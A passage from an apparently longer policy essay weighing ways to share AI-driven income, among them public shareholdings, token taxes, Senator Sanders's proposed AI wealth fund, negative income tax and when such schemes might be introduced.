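In principle, taxes and shares can give people the same income. If the public owned 30 percent of every company and divided the dividends equally, each person would receive as much as from a 30 percent tax on all dividends, with the revenue divided equally. If the economy grew tenfold, as in the earlier projections, the public would need to own about 7 percent of all shares to pay every household $95,000 a year.

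Growiec and colleagues compare many of these policies in a model in which AI can do all essential work. AI software becomes abundant, so the hardware it runs on limits growth, and eventually nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. They conclude that a policy can reduce inequality permanently only if it redistributes that income. Universal basic capital does, and so does a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxing it.

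A basic income fixed in dollars would soon become insignificant relative to the economy. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year, dividends that started at $15,000 and grew with it would reach about $101,000 after 20 years, while a basic income of $15,000 would stay the same. Congress could get the same result as dividends by linking the basic income to capital income. But owners of capital would then have a reason to lobby for slower increases, and Congress could slow them by changing one line of the formula.

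(Growiec and colleagues also say that an equal payment doesn't reduce inequality by itself, and that only the tax behind it does. That is true only of the gap in dollars. If one person has $10,000 and another has $100,000, giving both $50,000 leaves the gap at $90,000 but cuts the ratio from ten to one to two and a half to one. The payment also raises the median.)

A token tax charges for each piece of text that an AI model processes. Using the same model, Growiec and colleagues find that such a tax could help at first, while a few companies earn a lot from AI software, but would matter less and less as income shifted to hardware. The New York politician Alex Bores has proposed an "AI Dividend" funded by a token tax and by government stakes in leading AI companies (Semafor's *Debatable*). The stakes would be a more lasting source of funding than the tax if the companies also owned the data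 centres.

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that governments limit how many robots and how much compute companies can produce, auction permits to produce them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". This would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, because companies would have to pay before they had built a factory and so could not avoid the charge by moving it later. The plan would still require countries to agree on the limits and inspect one another's industry.

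Universal basic compute, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has floated, would give everyone a share of AI capacity to use, sell or donate. Most people would presumably rent theirs out, since few would have a use for it. If half of all income in the tenfold economy went to owners of compute and the public owned 1 percent of the capacity, each household would get $11,200 a year. A fixed share of capacity would be much better than a fixed amount, because the value of a fixed amount would fall as chips improved.

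A negative income tax has some appeal when nobody knows how far wages will fall, because it costs little while most people work and grows automatically if they lose their jobs. The government might guarantee $20,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents of it for each dollar a person earned. Someone earning $10,000 would receive $15,000, and someone earning $40,000 would receive nothing. For people with no other income, the scheme is the same as a basic income, and a government could cancel it just as easily.

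*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, assesses eleven policies on how much power they give people, how well they protect living standards, how well they hold up in different scenarios and how feasible they are. These criteria can conflict. A negative income tax protects living standards but gives recipients no control over the machines, while handing out shares gives them some control but is harder to bring about. A separate DeepMind paper with the same title uses automated agents to assess 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax as a "least regret" choice. Automated agents are useful for checking many combinations, but their assessments aren't evidence of how voters or owners would behave.

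### The Sanders bill and what is already law

The most ambitious proposal in Congress is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Fortune, 2026), including any that reach that size later (Newsday, 2026). Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

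Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent of that would give each American about $1,000 a year. To pay everyone $50,000 a year, the fund would have to be worth almost 50 times as much. That is possible if AI companies receive most of the economy's income, but the gains might go to firms that the bill doesn't cover, such as those that make robots or own power plants. A tax on all capital income wouldn't require Congress to guess which firms will do best.

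A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought would hurt the public. This would give the public more influence over AI than any basic income could. But whoever controlled the commission would have half the votes in every major AI company, and a president who filled it with loyalists might be more dangerous to the clerk than a dozen rival chief executives.

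Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would drive AI companies abroad. A tax paid in stock is harder to escape by moving abroad than an annual tax on profits, since the fund would still own half of a company that moved to Singapore. The greater risk is that founders would start their next company there.

The bill, Bores's dividend and OpenAI's public wealth fund are all still proposals. Nicastro (2026) points out in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify where the money would come from. No country has permanently introduced a universal basic income, according to Growiec and colleagues.

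The closest scheme in American law is far smaller. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grew by 25 percent a year after inflation, each child would have about $55,000 at 18, which would yield less than $3,000 a year at a 5 percent return. If it grew by a more ordinary 7 percent a year, the child would have about $3,400 at 18. Most of today's adults get nothing from the scheme unless they have a child who qualifies.

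### Whether shares are safer than payments

Dynan and colleagues give several reasons to think public ownership would last longer than a tax. Narrow majorities in Congress often change tax rates, but selling or giving away the public's shares would face more legal and political obstacles. People may also see dividends as money they have earned rather than as welfare. Finally, companies use accounting to shield profits from tax for the benefit of their shareholders, who would now include the public.

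A sovereign wealth fund would give people the weakest legal protection against losing their income. The government would own the shares, so Congress could spend the returns on something else, as Alaska's legislature has done with much of the money for the state's dividend. If people owned the shares personally, the Constitution would give them stronger protection as private property.

But if people could sell their personal shares, many would do so because they needed the cash, and a few buyers would end up with most of the shares. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that the shares must not be transferable. Dynan and colleagues describe claims on a government fund that people can't trade or borrow against. The more restrictions the government adds, the more such a claim resembles a Social Security benefit, which Congress can reduce without compensation. A court might decide that the clerk's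 claim was never property.

Russia tried something similar in the 1990s. From 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for a few dollars, and others put them into funds that disappeared. Later in the decade, some companies issued large numbers of new shares to insiders. If a person owns one of a company's 1,000 shares and the company sells 9,000 more to its managers for almost nothing, that person still owns the share, but their stake falls from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent and loses about nine tenths of its value.

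Sceptics conclude that shares are worthless unless owners can enforce their rights. To collect a dividend, the clerk needs the company to recognise her as an owner and its directors to pay out profits instead of reinvesting them all. If they cheat her, she needs a court that will hear the case and police who will enforce the ruling. If those institutions fail, her shares give her none of the leverage her labour once did.

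This is a strong objection to the idea that ownership could replace political power, but shares would still give people some protection from an unfriendly majority. If voters or lawmakers turned against people without jobs while the courts stayed independent, Congress could cut a basic income within weeks, but would find it much harder to take private shares. If a dictator controlled the courts, both would be at risk. Trammell and Ho suggest that wide ownership might also make a coup less likely, since a few rich people would control fewer of the machines they could use to carry one out.

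### Control over the machines themselves

Trammell and Ho describe one way to make ownership more than a legal claim. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment fitted with a "kill switch" that could shut it down or even destroy it, and could use the switch as workers now use strikes. Trammell and Ho present this as an extreme case to illustrate the principle and acknowledge that it could be very dangerous.

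Giving each household control of an equal part of the country's machines would have an advantage over the engineered viruses that Trammell and Patel mention as a possible source of power. One angry person could do little harm, but a tenth of households acting together could stop about a tenth of production. The effect would depend on how many people agreed, as it does in a strike.

However, the machines would have to be hard to replace. Owners could build new factories without switches, and after a few years the old ones might account for a tiny part of output. A government could try to stop the protest by disabling the switches or arresting the people who used them, and hackers might trigger millions of switches at once. To prevent all this, the law would have to require switches in new machines and somebody would have to enforce it, so people would again depend on a government that followed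 the law.

Switches that paused machines would be safer than ones that destroyed them. Alternatively, AI systems could be required to get approval from several independent bodies, such as Congress, the courts and elected citizens' representatives, before using force or stopping benefits. If the AI reliably followed such a rule, no single official could override the rule. But it would help only if it was in place before anyone gained the power to refuse it.

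### Acting while people are still needed

If people lose bargaining power when they lose their jobs, they should secure their future income while employers and governments still need them. Leicht thinks institutions tend to outlast the conditions that created them. If so, a fund set up in 2027 might still pay people long after they had lost the power to demand one.

Dynan and colleagues also see a risk in waiting. If the gains go mainly to rich owners, those owners may become powerful enough to block some policies before anyone is sure those policies are needed. Competition from Chinese imports did lasting damage to many American towns before politicians seriously discussed how to respond.

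Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute replies in Semafor that debating an unaffordable new benefit for a collapse in jobs that hasn't happened is fruitless. If Albrecht is right, introducing a heavy capital tax early would lower the wages that most people still live on. Nicastro cites Cato research linking higher corporate taxes to less research and fewer patents, and doubts that a government with large unfunded pension promises should manage more money.

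Starting small would limit these costs. Dynan and colleagues suggest modest public purchases of shares, which Congress could expand later. If the government invested 1 percent of today's output every year for ten years and the money grew by 5 percent a year, the fund would reach about $3.8 trillion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $550. That would be too little to replace wages if they collapsed within a decade, but the fund would establish that the public owns shares and is entitled to the dividends. Buying early is a bargain only if share prices don't already reflect the profits investors expect from AI.

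Congress could instead pass a law now that takes effect only if certain things happen, for example if capital's share of income rises above a set level. Bores's plan has such triggers. They would let people who disagree about AI agree on a policy, since those who expect no collapse in jobs would also expect never to pay for it. The choice of trigger matters because some measures could miss the problem. Official unemployment, for example, counts only people who are looking for work, so it could stay low while millions gave up looking. A later Congress could also repeal the law just before it took effect, when owners of capital had the most to lose from it.

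People have the most bargaining power while their labour is still needed, which is also when they feel the least need to use it. Someone with a good salary may not want to pay higher taxes to insure against losing it, and Americans currently prefer job programmes to cash payments. By the time most voters want a basic income, owners might no longer need their labour. An early scheme is therefore more likely to pass if it offers something people want now, such as a yearly dividend.

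Slowing automation would give people more time to secure incomes that don't depend on labour. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless to keep human labour essential forever, but a temporary delay could help, depending on what people did with the time. Suppose automation would raise a household's annual income from $95,000 to $230,000 if transfers grew with the economy, and cut it to $23,000 if they didn't. With a 60 percent chance of the good outcome, a five-year delay would cost the household about $260,000 on average. If Congress used those years to pass laws that raised the chance to 80 percent, the household would make up the loss in a little over six years. If the chance rose by only one percentage point, recovering the loss would take more than a century.

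These figures leave out the delay to medical advances and the risk that another country would not slow down. They also depend on people keeping their jobs and leverage during the slowdown. A slowdown limited to American companies might not preserve either, because foreign firms could automate the same work and sell the products in the United States.
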